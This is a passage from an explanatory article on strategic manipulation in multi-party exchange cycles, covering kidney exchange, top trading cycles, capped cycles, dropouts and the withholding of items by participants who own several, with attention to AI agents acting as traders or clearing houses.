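# Strategic manipulation when AI agents clear multi-party exchange cycles

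## What is an exchange cycle, and where might AI agents clear one?

An exchange cycle is a ring of participants in which each gives an item to the next and receives one from the previous, without payment. Economists have studied such cycles mainly where money is illegal or unwelcome, above all in kidney transplantation. AI agents, programs built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), now buy, sell and negotiate for people. An agent could also join an exchange cycle on someone's behalf, and it could misstate what that person wants, hide items or back out.

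Barter is difficult because two parties seldom want exactly what the other has. Krishnan and Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, give the example of an apple farmer who wants chickens and a chicken farmer who wants an electric toothbrush and has no need of apples, so the two cannot trade. Suppose a third person has a toothbrush and wants apples. The apple farmer could trade apples for the toothbrush and then offer the toothbrush for chickens, but the chickens might be gone by then. A three-way exchange cycle avoids this risk because all three goods change hands at once. The apples go to the toothbrush's owner, the toothbrush goes to the chicken farmer, and the chickens go to the apple farmer.

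For this to work, somebody has to know what all three people have and want. Money makes that unnecessary, since the apple farmer can sell to anyone who likes apples without knowing about the toothbrush. Exchange cycles therefore matter most where people cannot use money. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) calls kidney exchange a typical market without prices, because many countries forbid the sale of organs.

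### Kidney exchange

On 25 March 2025, 90,489 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, according to *Kidney Exchange*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Chen and de Raaij, 2026). Some of these patients have a sibling or spouse who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Two such patient-donor pairs can help each other if each donor is compatible with the other's patient. Three or more pairs can do the same in a ring.

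A kidney programme finds the rings by drawing a compatibility graph, with a node for each patient-donor pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. An exchange cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. A donor can give only one kidney, so two cycles that share a pair cannot both go ahead. A cycle packing is a set of cycles in which no node appears twice. Clearing means choosing which cycles to carry out, given everyone's reports. The clearing house is the body or program that collects the reports and makes the choice.

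Suppose there are four patient-donor pairs, A, B, C and D. A's donor can give to B's patient and B's donor to A's patient, so those two pairs could swap. B's donor can also give to C's patient, C's donor to D's patient, and D's donor to B's patient, which makes a three-way cycle. Both cycles include B, so the clearing house can pick only one. If it aims to maximize transplants, it picks the three-way cycle, and A's patient keeps waiting.

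Real programmes also limit the length of a ring. If the operations took place one after another, a donor could withdraw once their own patient had received a kidney, and no law could compel the donor to proceed. Hospitals therefore operate on everyone in the ring at the same time. A ring of three pairs requires six simultaneous operations, and Chen and de Raaij give three pairs as the usual limit. The cycle cap is the largest number of participants allowed in one cycle.

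With a cap of L on cycle length, the clearing problem is an optimization over every cycle c whose length l(c) is at most L. The variable x(c) is 1 if the cycle goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The goal is to maximize the sum of l(c)·x(c), which is the number of patients who receive a kidney. For every node, the x(c) of the cycles passing through it must add up to no more than 1, so that no donor gives twice. A cap can reduce the number of transplants. If four pairs form a single ring and have no other arrows between them, four patients get transplants without a cap and none do with a cap of three.

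Surgery is the reason for that limit, so it need not apply to other goods. For nearly three decades, Slovenia has run a system that cancels debts among firms. If one firm owes a second, the second owes a third and the third owes the first, all three can reduce their debts by the same amount without moving any cash. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) describes the system as covering tens of thousands of firms, with long cycles among them. The long cycles depended on a few participants. Removing one group of firms from the study's calculation reduced the amount cleared by 55.5% on average, although that group held only 12.8% of the submitted debt.

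Digital trades, unlike kidney exchanges, also don't need operating theatres. *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (2026) proposes a protocol in which software agents negotiate the settlement of linked invoices and a verifier then either completes the whole transaction or changes nothing, so no firm can take its benefit and then back out. Long cycles would still be fragile, because every participant has to agree before the verifier acts. If each participant agrees 90% of the time, independently of the others, a cycle of three succeeds about 73% of the time and a cycle of ten about 35%. The paper's main hypothesis is similarly that chains of three firms will hold up better than longer cycles as consent becomes less reliable.

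### Misreports, withholding and two tests for a rule

A misreport is any report that differs from the truth about preferences, items held or constraints. In the four-pair example, B's doctors might prefer the kidney from A's donor, who is younger than D's. If they report truthfully, the clearing house chooses the ring of three, and B's patient gets the kidney from D's donor. If they falsely declare that kidney unsuitable, the arrow from D to B disappears and the ring is no longer possible. The clearing house then arranges the swap with A that B's doctors wanted, and the patients of C and D get no kidney.

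Withholding means keeping some items out of the common pool, usually to trade them privately. Suppose one hospital looks after both A and B. If it reports both pairs, the ring goes ahead and one of its patients receives a kidney. If it reports neither and swaps in-house, two of its patients receive kidneys, but the total across all hospitals drops from three transplants to two. Such a hospital is a multi-item participant, one party that controls several nodes in the graph.

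A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Picking the packing with the most transplants is not strategyproof, as the lie by B's doctors shows. A lottery is strategyproof if participants draw a random order and each in turn takes the item they rank highest among those left. Lying cannot move anyone up the order, and a false ranking can only get them the same item or a worse one.

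The lottery suits people who bring nothing, but someone who brings a good item and draws a late turn may leave with a worse one. A rule is individually rational if each participant does at least as well under it as they would on their own. For markets in which everybody owns one object, *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026) defines this as each person receiving an object they find at least as desirable as the one they brought. Whether a rule meets the condition depends on who counts as a participant. The ring of three is individually rational for every patient-donor pair, since A's patient is still waiting as before, but not for the hospital that has both A and B, which could have had two transplants by itself.

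In Chen and de Raaij's model, hospitals can hide pairs but cannot hide whether two reported pairs are compatible. AI agents trading most other goods would probably have more room to submit false rankings, because no laboratory test can establish whether someone really prefers one novel to another.

### Delegate, manager or clearing house

AI systems could take any of three places in such a market, and the risks differ from one to the next.

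A delegated agent reports, negotiates or trades for one person or organisation, its principal. It must find out what the principal wants, turn that into a report, and accept or refuse what the clearing house offers. It typically brings one item, so the main worry is that it will submit a false ranking, either to deceive or because it misunderstood.

Other agents, such as one in charge of a company's stock, machine time or unpaid invoices, would manage many items, as a hospital manages many patient-donor pairs. Such an agent would have an incentive to withhold some items from the exchange. The invoice protocol lets a firm advertise what it could clear without revealing its accounts, which protects trade secrets but would presumably also make withholding hard to spot. If an AI provider's agents served thousands of customers in the same market and coordinated with each other, the provider would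 in effect be one large participant with many items, even though each customer had engaged a personal delegate.

An AI model could also be the clearing house. It would then have nothing of its own to trade, and the concerns would be mistakes and favouritism. The job does not require a language model, since kidney programmes use conventional optimisation software. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) nonetheless tested language models on the computation in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2 and three other models of its period written preference lists and asked for valid allocations, including in markets where each participant starts with one object. The models' performance fell rapidly as the markets grew.

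### What economists expect of agent markets

Some AI agents have already traded for people in trials at the AI company Anthropic. Claude agents sold employees' belongings in Project Deal and traded employees' books in *Project Swap* (2026).

The economic case for wider use rests on transaction costs, the effort of finding a partner, learning prices, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much of how firms and markets are organised. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to do this work at very low cost. They conclude that agents could make practical some trading rules that have gone unused because it costs too much to ask people for their preferences, verify who they are and hold them to their commitments. Their argument is general, but it also applies to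 exchange cycles, which need full preferences from everyone, known identities and participants who do not walk away.

Making it easier to participate can also overload a market. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of hiring, where applications are now so easy to send that many firms receive several times as many as before. A clearing house might have a similar problem if agents filed speculative offers in bulk and then declined the rings they were placed in.

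Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more worried about the result. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they expect an economy of AI agents to arise without anyone planning it, closely tied to the human one. Agents would negotiate faster than people can supervise, and a sudden failure could spread to ordinary markets, as when automated trading set off the "flash crash" of 2010. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If a clearing rule rewards clever misreporting, then whoever can afford the best agent gains at the expense of honest participants. A strategyproof rule removes that advantage, because a cheap agent that reports the truth does at least as well as it could by misreporting.

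Experiments so far give these hopes limited support. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents in place of people to repeat classic laboratory studies of the double auction, in which buyers and sellers post bids and offers at the same time. Prices settled more slowly than among humans, or never settled, and the trades were less efficient.

Barter went even worse in the experiment by Krishnan and Imas. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and bargained with other agents in pairs. With eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs did not help much. Success reached 100% only when the experimenters added money and an exchange. This is a good reason to use money where it is available, but it is weaker evidence about exchange cycles, which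 are meant to replace pairwise bargaining. If exactly one agent wants each good in such a market, the wants always form cycles, and a simple program could satisfy everyone in a single step.

### Has anyone built one?

Searches of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published system or experiment in which AI agents clear exchange cycles of three or more parties with items they own, though one may exist unpublished or under another name. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) gives some reason to think the gap is real. It surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and identifies allocation, the step that settles who gets what, as the layer missing from protocols for commerce between agents.

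Most barter experiments with agents involve only two-party trades. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), simulated agents each produce one of three goods and need the other two. The rules allow only two-party swaps, although the setting seems well suited to exchange cycles because there is no currency. The agent that receives an offer can take the goods and deliver nothing in return. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with LLM agents and with purpose-built statistical agents in a game of trading coloured chips, and each trade in that game also has two parties.

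Hoshino and colleagues come closest to testing AI agents as delegates. Their LLM agents, five on each side of a market, submitted rankings to several fixed rules. One was top trading cycles (TTC), in which everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining item and everyone in a resulting cycle trades. The agents traded priorities, such as a student's claim to a place at a particular school, rather than goods, and a conventional algorithm did the clearing. Hosseini and colleagues come closest to testing AI as the clearing house, but their models only worked out allocations, and no trades followed.

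The invoice proposal would go furthest, with an experiment that feeds the same stream of invoices to four mechanisms: a central program, agents that look for short chains of debt, agents that look for cycles, and a market that allows both. The paper leaves that experiment to future work.

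## Does the top trading cycles rule make honest reporting safe?

The top trading cycles (TTC) rule makes honest reporting safe if each participant brings one item, cycles can be any length, and everyone completes the trade. TTC is then strategyproof, so no participant can get a better item by giving a false ranking. But some lies help the participant who tells them if cycle length is capped, people might drop out, or a participant brings several items.

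### How the rule works

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described the basic market in 1974, using houses as the items. Each participant owns one house, wants exactly one, and ranks all the houses without ties. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the mathematician David Gale suggested the top trading cycles rule to Scarf during an early presentation of the model.

TTC runs in rounds:

1. Everyone still in the market points to the owner of the item they like best among those left. People who like their own item best point to themselves.
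2. Everyone in a cycle takes the item they pointed to and leaves.
3. The others point again, and the rounds continue until nobody is left.

Every round produces at least one cycle. Because the number of participants is finite, a path that follows the arrows from any participant must eventually return to someone it has already passed, which closes a cycle. A participant who points to themselves is a cycle of one.

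Suppose A, B, C and D own items a, b, c and d. A likes b best and B likes a best. C ranks a first, then d, then c. D ranks b first, then c, then d. In the first round A and B point to each other, C points to A, and D points to B. A and B swap and leave. In the second round C's favourite among the remaining items is d and D's is c, so they swap too. A and B get their first choices, and C and D get their second.

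### Why a false ranking gains nothing

C would rather have had item a. To get it, C would have to be in a cycle with A, so a chain of arrows would have to lead from A back to C. But A and B point to each other whatever C reports, so their cycle removes item a without including C.

The same reasoning covers every market of this kind. Suppose a participant who reports honestly leaves in round five. Every item they would have preferred to the one they received was taken in rounds one to four. The members of a first-round cycle point only to one another, so the participant's report cannot break it up. The members of a second-round cycle point to one another or, in round one, to someone in a first-round cycle, so the report cannot break up that cycle either. The same holds for rounds three and four, so the preferred items go to the same people whatever the participant reports. A lie might let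 the participant leave earlier, but only with an item that would still have been available in round five, and honest reporting already gets them the best of those.

Roth (1982) proved in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that the top trading cycles (TTC) rule is strategyproof in this market. TTC is also group strategyproof. An agent therefore does not need to forecast other participants' rankings, although a language model may not recognise this and may misreport anyway.

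### The core, and why there is no rival rule

TTC also gives groups no reason to trade privately, because its allocation is in the core. An allocation is in the core if no group could do better by exchanging its members' own items among themselves. A group can be a single participant, so every core allocation is individually rational. A group can also include all participants, so every core allocation is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The lack of incentive to trade privately should matter for AI agents, which could easily find partners for such trades.

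A breakaway group can "do better" in two senses: every member gains, or at least one member gains and none loses. Suppose A likes b best, C likes a best, and B ranks a, then c, then b. A ring of three could give A item b, B item c and C item a. But if A and B left C out and swapped, B would gain and A would still have b. That swap rules out the ring under the second definition but not the first. Roth and Postlewaite, in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, showed that exactly one allocation survives under the second definition when nobody has ties in their ranking. TTC finds that allocation, which here is the swap between A and B. According to *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2021), the core under this definition can be empty when there are ties.

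In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that TTC is the only rule for this market that is individually rational, efficient and strategyproof. Other rules can satisfy two of the three conditions. The lottery for turns described earlier is efficient and strategyproof but not individually rational. A ban on all trade is individually rational and strategyproof, but it is inefficient because it prevents every beneficial exchange.

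Coreno and Feng (2024), in *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation*, have since shown that Ma's theorem holds even if the rule only has to prevent people from gaining by one simple lie, shortening the list of items they would accept. Under any other efficient and individually rational rule in this market, somebody will sometimes gain by telling that lie.

### What a cap on cycle length does

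Now suppose that only two-way swaps are possible. A ranks b first and c second, B ranks c first and a second, and C ranks a first and b second. Each ranks its own item last, so any two of them could swap, but only one swap can go ahead. The rule chooses A and B if it can, otherwise B and C, and otherwise A and C.

| | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of two, everyone honest | b (first choice) | a (second choice) | c (own item) |
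| Cap of two, B calls a unacceptable | a (own item) | c (first choice) | b (second choice) |
| No cap, everyone honest | b (first choice) | c (first choice) | a (first choice) |

With the cap on cycle length, B gains by declaring A's item unacceptable, because that rules out the swap with A and the clearing house swaps B and C instead. Without the cap, TTC carries out the three-way exchange and B gains nothing by lying.

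A different order of priority would not solve the problem. In *Robust Exchange*, Kamada and Yasuda (2025) studied rules that always carry out a cycle if it fits within the cap and gives each of its members their first choice. They proved that no such rule is strategyproof when the cap is at least two but smaller than the number of participants. Their proof starts from the same three rankings. A cap of two leaves somebody out, say A. If A claims to like c best, A and C are each other's first choice, since C already ranks a first. The rule then has to let them swap, and A gets c, its second choice, instead of nothing. B or C could do the same if left out instead.

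Antonio Nicolò and Carmelo Rodríguez-Álvarez (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They proved that no capped rule can be individually rational, strategyproof and as efficient as the cap allows, even if participants can lie only about which items they would accept. B told this kind of lie in the table, and so did the doctors about the older donor's kidney.

The conflict is milder where people care only whether an item is acceptable. For two-way kidney swaps where all compatible kidneys count as equally good, Roth and two co-authors found strategyproof rules in 2005 that make as many swaps as possible. AI agents would often trade goods that their principals rank more finely, so this exception would probably help them less.

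### Dropouts, and why so few markets use TTC

An uncapped cycle can still fail after the clearing house announces it. If one person withdraws and keeps their item, the person who was due to receive it has to keep theirs too, and so on around the cycle until everyone still has their original item.

TTC is vulnerable to dropouts because it tends to produce long cycles. In Kamada and Yasuda's simulations of markets with 200 participants and random rankings, a fifth of the participants were in cycles of 18 or more. If each person has a 2% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, a cycle of 18 fails about 30% of the time. Larger markets are more vulnerable because their cycles are longer. Kamada and Yasuda proved that, with random rankings and any fixed dropout rate, the share of participants who end up with somebody else's item falls towards zero as the market grows.

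The risk of dropouts also gives people a reason to lie under TTC. Take the three participants from the table, without a cap. If they are honest, they form one ring in which each is due to get their first choice. A could instead claim to like c best and get a two-way swap with C. Let p be the chance that any one participant drops out. The ring survives with probability (1 − p)³ and the swap with probability (1 − p)². Let v be A's gain from c as a share of A's gain from b. A gains by lying if v(1 − p)² > (1 − p)³, which simplifies to v > 1 − p. If the dropout risk is 10%, A does better by lying whenever c is worth more than 90% as much as b. Kamada and Yasuda proved that such cases exist in every market with three or more participants and any risk of dropouts.

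According to the formula, when p is small, only people who are almost indifferent between two items have a reason to lie. A clearing house for digital goods could remove this motive by taking custody of every item before it runs TTC, so that nobody could withdraw. The invoice protocol described earlier still allows withdrawal, because each firm has to agree to the finished cycle.

Kamada and Yasuda think long cycles and dropouts explain why TTC is rare in practice. Kidney programmes use related rules, but with short cycles. New Orleans used TTC to assign school places for one year, and New York City used a version for several years to reassign high-school students. San Francisco's school board approved it but never put it into effect. Schools can tolerate withdrawals better than most markets because a school can usually take one more student than planned, which lets the rest of the cycle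 go ahead.

That explanation rests on a model and simulations, not on records of why organisers rejected the rule. Biró, Klijn and Pápai (2022), in *Serial Rules in a Multi-Unit Shapley-Scarf Market*, point to another possible obstacle, which is that rules based on TTC are harder to explain than rules in which people take turns. This would presumably be less of a problem for software agents, but it might still be one for their principals.

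Kamada and Yasuda propose an alternative to TTC that caps the length of cycles. It first carries out every cycle within the cap that gives all its members their first choice, then goes down a fixed list of participants and gives each one still waiting the best item they can get through a short, acceptable cycle. In simulations with 1,000 participants and a 10% dropout rate, the capped rule, with caps from two to five, did better than TTC. With 200 participants and a 5% dropout rate, the results were mixed because TTC gave more people items they liked very much but also left more people with items they liked very little. When people from broken cycles could try again, TTC did better only if all of them returned and nobody dropped out a second time.

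The new rule cannot be strategyproof because it has a cap and always carries out those first-choice cycles. In a market with frequent dropouts, some participants can gain by lying under TTC too, so none of these rules makes honest reporting fully safe there.

### When one participant owns several items

TTC extends easily to people with more than one item. They stay in the market until all their items have gone, and they receive one item for each one they give up. But honest reporting is then no longer always best. *A Complexity Approach for Core-Selecting Exchange under Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences* (Fujita, Lesca and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who has two laptops and wants another person's desktop computer.

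Call the two people Ana and Ben. Ana ranks the desktop first, then her good laptop, then her old one. Ben, who owns the desktop, ranks the good laptop first, then the old laptop, then the desktop. If Ana is honest, she points to the desktop, Ben points to the good laptop, and they swap. Ana ends up with the desktop and her old laptop.

She can do better in three ways:

- She can hide the good laptop. Ben then points to the old one, and Ana ends up with the desktop and the good laptop.
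- She can split her holdings between two accounts. One has the good laptop and asks to keep it, while the other offers the old laptop for the desktop.
- She can report everything she owns but claim to like the good laptop best. In the first round she points to herself and keeps it, and in the second she trades the old laptop for the desktop.

All three manipulations give the same result. Fujita and colleagues proved more generally that, under their version of TTC, a single false ranking can achieve anything that hiding or splitting can. AI agents could probably open extra accounts very easily, but under this rule the accounts would gain them nothing that a false ranking couldn't. Identity checks and audits of what people own would not ensure honest reporting, because Ana could still submit the false ranking.

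No rule that is efficient and individually rational can prevent this kind of manipulation. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have lexicographic preferences, meaning that they compare sets of items by the best item first and use the next best only to break a tie. Any such rule must then give Ana the desktop, but it could give the good laptop to either of them. If the rule lets Ana keep the good laptop, Ben can claim to prefer his desktop to the old laptop. Every trade he then appears to accept gives him the good laptop, so he gains. If the rule gives the good laptop to Ben, Ana can claim to prefer it to the desktop. The only trade she then appears to accept lets her keep it, so she gains.

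Sönmez (1999) proved the general result behind such examples in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*. Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, states the theorem for markets where the core is never empty. If such a market has a strategyproof, individually rational and efficient rule, the rule must choose from the core, and everyone must be indifferent between all core allocations. With one item each and no ties, the core contains a single allocation, so this condition holds. It fails in the laptop market, because both ways of settling who gets the good laptop are in the core, and Ana and Ben disagree about which is better.

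The conflict persists when each participant's items are identical, like a university's places for exchange students. Biró and colleagues report that no rule for such markets combines individual rationality with even weakened forms of efficiency and strategyproofness. Strategyproof rules exist for participants with several items, but Coreno and Feng report that they either largely ignore who owned what at the start or leave a great many worthwhile trades unmade.

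### Augmented TTC

Fujita and colleagues instead gave up strategyproofness. Their rule, augmented TTC, always chooses an allocation in the core and lets people report that the value of one item depends on whether they get another.

In one of their examples, a diner wants beef most of all. If the diner gets beef, they want red wine next, but if they don't, they prefer cake to wine. Such preferences are conditionally lexicographic, meaning that there is always a next best item, which depends on what the person already has. The diner reports them as a branching list, with one ranking to use if they get the beef and another if they don't.

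The rounds then run as in ordinary TTC, except that people point to the best remaining item given what they have already received. Suppose the diner brings bread and rice. The owner of the beef wants the bread, and the owners of the wine and the cake both want the rice. In the first round, the diner trades the bread for the beef. In the second, the diner points to the wine and trades the rice for it, and the cake stays with its owner. If the beef's owner had preferred to keep the beef, the diner would have pointed to the cake next and traded the rice for it.

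Ana's lie still works under augmented TTC, since her preferences are a simple case of the kind it accepts. But Fujita and colleagues proved that the gain from lying is limited, because no lie gets a participant a better top item than honesty does. Ana gets the desktop either way, and her lie improves only her second item. They also showed that finding a profitable lie can be computationally hard. Coreno and Feng added that nobody gains by moving another person's item to the bottom of their own list.

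These limits are reassuring for a participant who mainly wants one particular item. They would be less reassuring for an agent managing a warehouse or a block of machine time, where the second, third and tenth choices may together be worth more than the first. Coreno and Feng give an example in which the owner of two items reports honestly under TTC and gets their first and fourth choices. By moving the first choice to the bottom of the list, the owner gets the second and third choices instead, and may well prefer that pair.

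For preferences like these, TTC keeps two weaker protections. Nobody gains by shortening their list of acceptable items, and no profitable lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honest reporting. The second protection should deter people who consider only the best and worst cases. An agent that could simulate the market from past reports would also see the cases in between, where lying is profitable.

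## Why do participants with several items gain by hiding some of them?

A participant with several items can gain by hiding some because it can trade those privately and still use the common pool for the rest. Ana, who had two laptops, cared which items she ended up with. By contrast, economists usually assume that hospitals and countries in a kidney exchange want as many transplants as possible for their own patients and don't mind whose kidney a patient gets. A hospital with this aim has no ranking to falsify, but it can still choose which patient-donor pairs to report.

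*Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (Colley, Manlove and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation from the four-pair example with countries in place of hospitals. Country H has two pairs that can swap at home, but the three-way cycle that maximizes transplants uses only one of them, along with both of country J's pairs. H therefore gains by withholding its pairs, as the hospital did.

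In this pool, the best plan has three transplants but the only individually rational plan has two, so no rule can always maximize transplants and also be individually rational for countries. Existing programmes handle this conflict in different ways. The Nordic countries merge all their pairs into one pool. Italy, Portugal and Spain each clear their own pool first and share only the leftover pairs, which protects each country but would lose the three-way cycle in the example.

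Ashlagi and Roth (2014) proved in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* that when cycles are capped at three pairs, the best individually rational plan, which gives each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone, may in the worst case complete only half of the possible transplants. In their simulations with hospitals of about ten pairs each, the average loss was less than one transplant.

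### Hiding the easy pairs

Ashlagi and Roth compare a marketplace to a public good because every item that comes to market creates opportunities for other traders. But a trader who can easily place its popular goods elsewhere may bring only the unpopular ones. Ashlagi and Roth call this free riding.

In kidney exchange, blood types largely determine which pairs are in demand. A type O donor can give to patients of any blood type if their tissue types are also compatible, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. Type O donors are scarce in the pool because most can give directly to their own patient and never need an exchange. *Design and Analysis of Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange Mechanisms Using Random Graphs* (Toulis and Parkes, 2014) estimates that 56% of the pairs in a typical pool want a kidney in greater demand than the one they offer, and that only 11% are in the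 opposite position.

Suppose a hospital has one pair with a type A patient and a type O donor, and another with a type O patient and a type A donor. If the hospital swaps the donors in-house, both patients get kidneys. If it reports both pairs, the clearing house will almost certainly find a use for the type O donor, so the type A patient gets a kidney, but the type O patient competes with many others. If 40% of those patients get kidneys, the hospital can expect about 1.4 transplants from reporting the pairs and two from withholding them.

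The clearing house could promise each hospital that at least as many of its type O patients would be treated as the hospital could treat on its own. Ashlagi and Roth show that hospitals would often still gain by holding a popular pair in reserve. In their example, a hospital has one pair with a type O donor and two pairs with type O patients, and the pair with the type O donor could swap with either of the other two.

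Let p be the chance that a type O patient without such a promise gets a kidney from the pool. If the hospital reports all three pairs, the type O donor's patient gets a kidney, the promise covers one type O patient, and the other has a chance of p. The hospital expects 2 + p transplants. Now suppose it reports only the two type O patients and waits for the result:

- If neither gets a kidney, the hospital swaps one of them in-house with the pair it held back, for a total of two transplants.
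- If one gets a kidney, the hospital swaps the other in-house, for a total of three.
- If both get kidneys, the pair it held back has no partner, and the total is two.

If the two patients' chances are independent, the hospital expects 2 + 2p(1 − p) transplants when it holds the pair back. This is more than the 2 + p it expects from full reporting whenever p is below one half. When p is 40%, for example, it expects 2.48 transplants from holding the pair back and 2.4 from full reporting.

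When hospitals withhold pairs for such small individual gains, the collective loss can be large. Ashlagi and Roth simulated ten hospitals with an average of ten pairs each, under a rule that maximizes transplants among reported pairs using cycles of at most three pairs. When every hospital reported all its pairs, about 52 patients got kidneys. When every hospital withheld the pairs it could match in-house, about 45 did, including those matched in-house. A hospital also gained more from withholding when the others were doing it, so the practice could spread.

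However, withholding can also leave a hospital worse off. Blom, Smeulders and Spieksma (2024), in *Rejection-proof mechanisms for multi-agent kidney exchange*, tested the same strategy in 1,800 simulated pools with different numbers and sizes of hospitals. In most combinations of number and size, a hospital that was alone in withholding gained on average, by up to 7.6%, but in some it lost on average, by up to 1.6%. Almost every combination included some pools in which withholding backfired. This can happen because a hidden pair cannot join a cycle with other hospitals' pairs, and sometimes that cycle would have helped more of the hospital's own patients.

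### Two hospitals and seven pairs

In the example with H and J, H did worse in the pool than it could have done alone. If only two-way swaps are possible, a clearing house can prevent this without reducing the total number of transplants. It can start from each hospital's in-house swaps and rearrange them to include more patients without dropping any who were already matched. Every hospital then does at least as well as it would by staying out. But a hospital may do even better by reporting only some of its pairs.

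In one example, seven pairs are in a line, numbered 1 to 7, and each pair can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital H has pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and hospital J has pairs 1, 5 and 6. Seven is odd, so at least one patient always goes without a kidney.

If the pair left over belongs to H, H can hide pairs 2 and 3 and swap them in-house. Pair 1 then has no partner, which leaves the clearing house with a line of four pairs, from 4 to 7. The only way to serve every pair in that line is to swap 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so all four of H's patients get kidneys.

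If the pair left over belongs to J, J can hide pairs 5 and 6 and swap them in-house. Pair 7 then has no partner, and the clearing house has to swap pair 1 with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4 to get the most transplants, so all three of J's patients get kidneys.

| Reports | Swaps through the clearing house | In-house swaps | H's transplants | J's transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything, pair 7 left over | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | none | 3 | 3 |
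| H hides 2 and 3 | 4–5, 6–7 | 2–3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both report everything, pair 1 left over | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | none | 4 | 2 |
| J hides 5 and 6 | 1–2, 3–4 | 5–6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hide | none | 2–3, 5–6 | 2 | 2 |

So no rule that always maximizes transplants among the reported pairs is strategyproof, even with two hospitals and two-way swaps. Guaranteeing each hospital as many transplants as it could achieve alone does not solve the problem, because each could achieve only two alone and already gets at least two when both report honestly.

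Choosing the leftover pair by lottery does not help either. H can secure four transplants by hiding pairs and J can secure three, so a rule would have to give them seven in total to remove both incentives to hide pairs, but only six are possible. A strategyproof rule must therefore leave some worthwhile swaps undone.

When only one hospital hides pairs, the total stays at six transplants, and hiding them only moves a transplant from one hospital to the other. If both hide pairs, the clearing house is left with pairs 1, 4 and 7, none of which can swap, and the total falls to four.

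The proof comes from an unpublished 2005 note by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, *Transplant Center Incentives in Kidney Exchange*, though later papers date it to 2007. Their original version used blood types and allowed two more swaps, but the argument was the same. They assumed that tissue types never prevent an exchange, so the problem would remain even if medicine removed that barrier. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) reduced the example to a simple line, credited it to Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, and extended the argument to lotteries.

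Economists had found a similar conflict in other markets. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, showed that every rule that always produces an efficient allocation is vulnerable to withholding, whether or not the rule is individually rational, and even if participants can recover only part of what they withhold. An AI agent could therefore gain by hiding machine time from an exchange even if it lost some of those hours before it could use them.

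### Rejecting the plan after seeing it

A hospital can also report everything, wait for the clearing house to announce a plan, and then pull out of the parts it dislikes. The dropouts discussed earlier were random, but here the hospital chooses which cycle to break.

Blom and colleagues give an example in which one hospital has pairs a, b and c, and other hospitals have pairs 1 to 4. The clearing house proposes two three-way cycles, one with a, 1 and 2 and the other with c, 3 and 4, which would give the hospital two of the six transplants. If the hospital instead accepts only the cycle with a and swaps b and c in-house, it gets three transplants. The patients in pairs 3 and 4 then get no transplant, and the total falls from six to five.

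No contract can prevent a hospital from rejecting a proposed cycle in kidney exchange, since donors remain free to withdraw. Rejecting a cycle is also safer than withholding pairs, because the hospital already knows what the clearing house is offering and rejects it only when it has something better. The main risk is that another hospital will reject a cycle the first hospital was counting on.

In simulations by Blom and colleagues, large hospitals benefited most from being able to wait. With two hospitals of 80 pairs each and patients modelled on the British programme, a hospital that withheld pairs lost 1.6% of its transplants on average, while one that rejected cycles gained 5.9%.

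Rejection did less damage overall than withholding pairs. The total fell by between zero and 8.9% when every hospital used rejection, depending on the number and size of the hospitals and on the patient data, and by between 4.2% and 19.3% when every hospital withheld pairs. This is probably because a clearing house with full information can propose good cycles between hospitals, and many of those cycles survive the rejections.

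AI agents could probably use this strategy easily wherever a trade needs final consent, since software can quickly compare each proposed plan with the trades available in-house. Taking custody of the goods first would prevent this and other dropouts, but it would not reveal goods an agent had never reported.

### Misstating practical limits

Countries may be able to manipulate an exchange even if they report every pair and accept the final plan. An international cycle can pass through several of a country's pairs in a row, leave, and return. Colley and colleagues studied programmes in which each country declares how many consecutive transplants it can handle and how many times one cycle may enter the country. These limits depend on operating theatres, transport and import rules, so other countries may find them hard to check.

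In the example at the start of this section, H could report both of its pairs but claim it cannot handle any transplants in an international cycle. That rules out the three-way cycle, and H gets its two transplants at home.

A false limit can also help a country choose between two international cycles. Colley and colleagues describe a pool in which one country has six pairs and the other has five. Call them K and L. There are two possible cycles of six pairs each, but they share one of K's pairs, so only one can go ahead:

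- The block cycle runs through four of K's pairs in a row and then two of L's.
- The alternating cycle switches countries at every step and includes three pairs from each.

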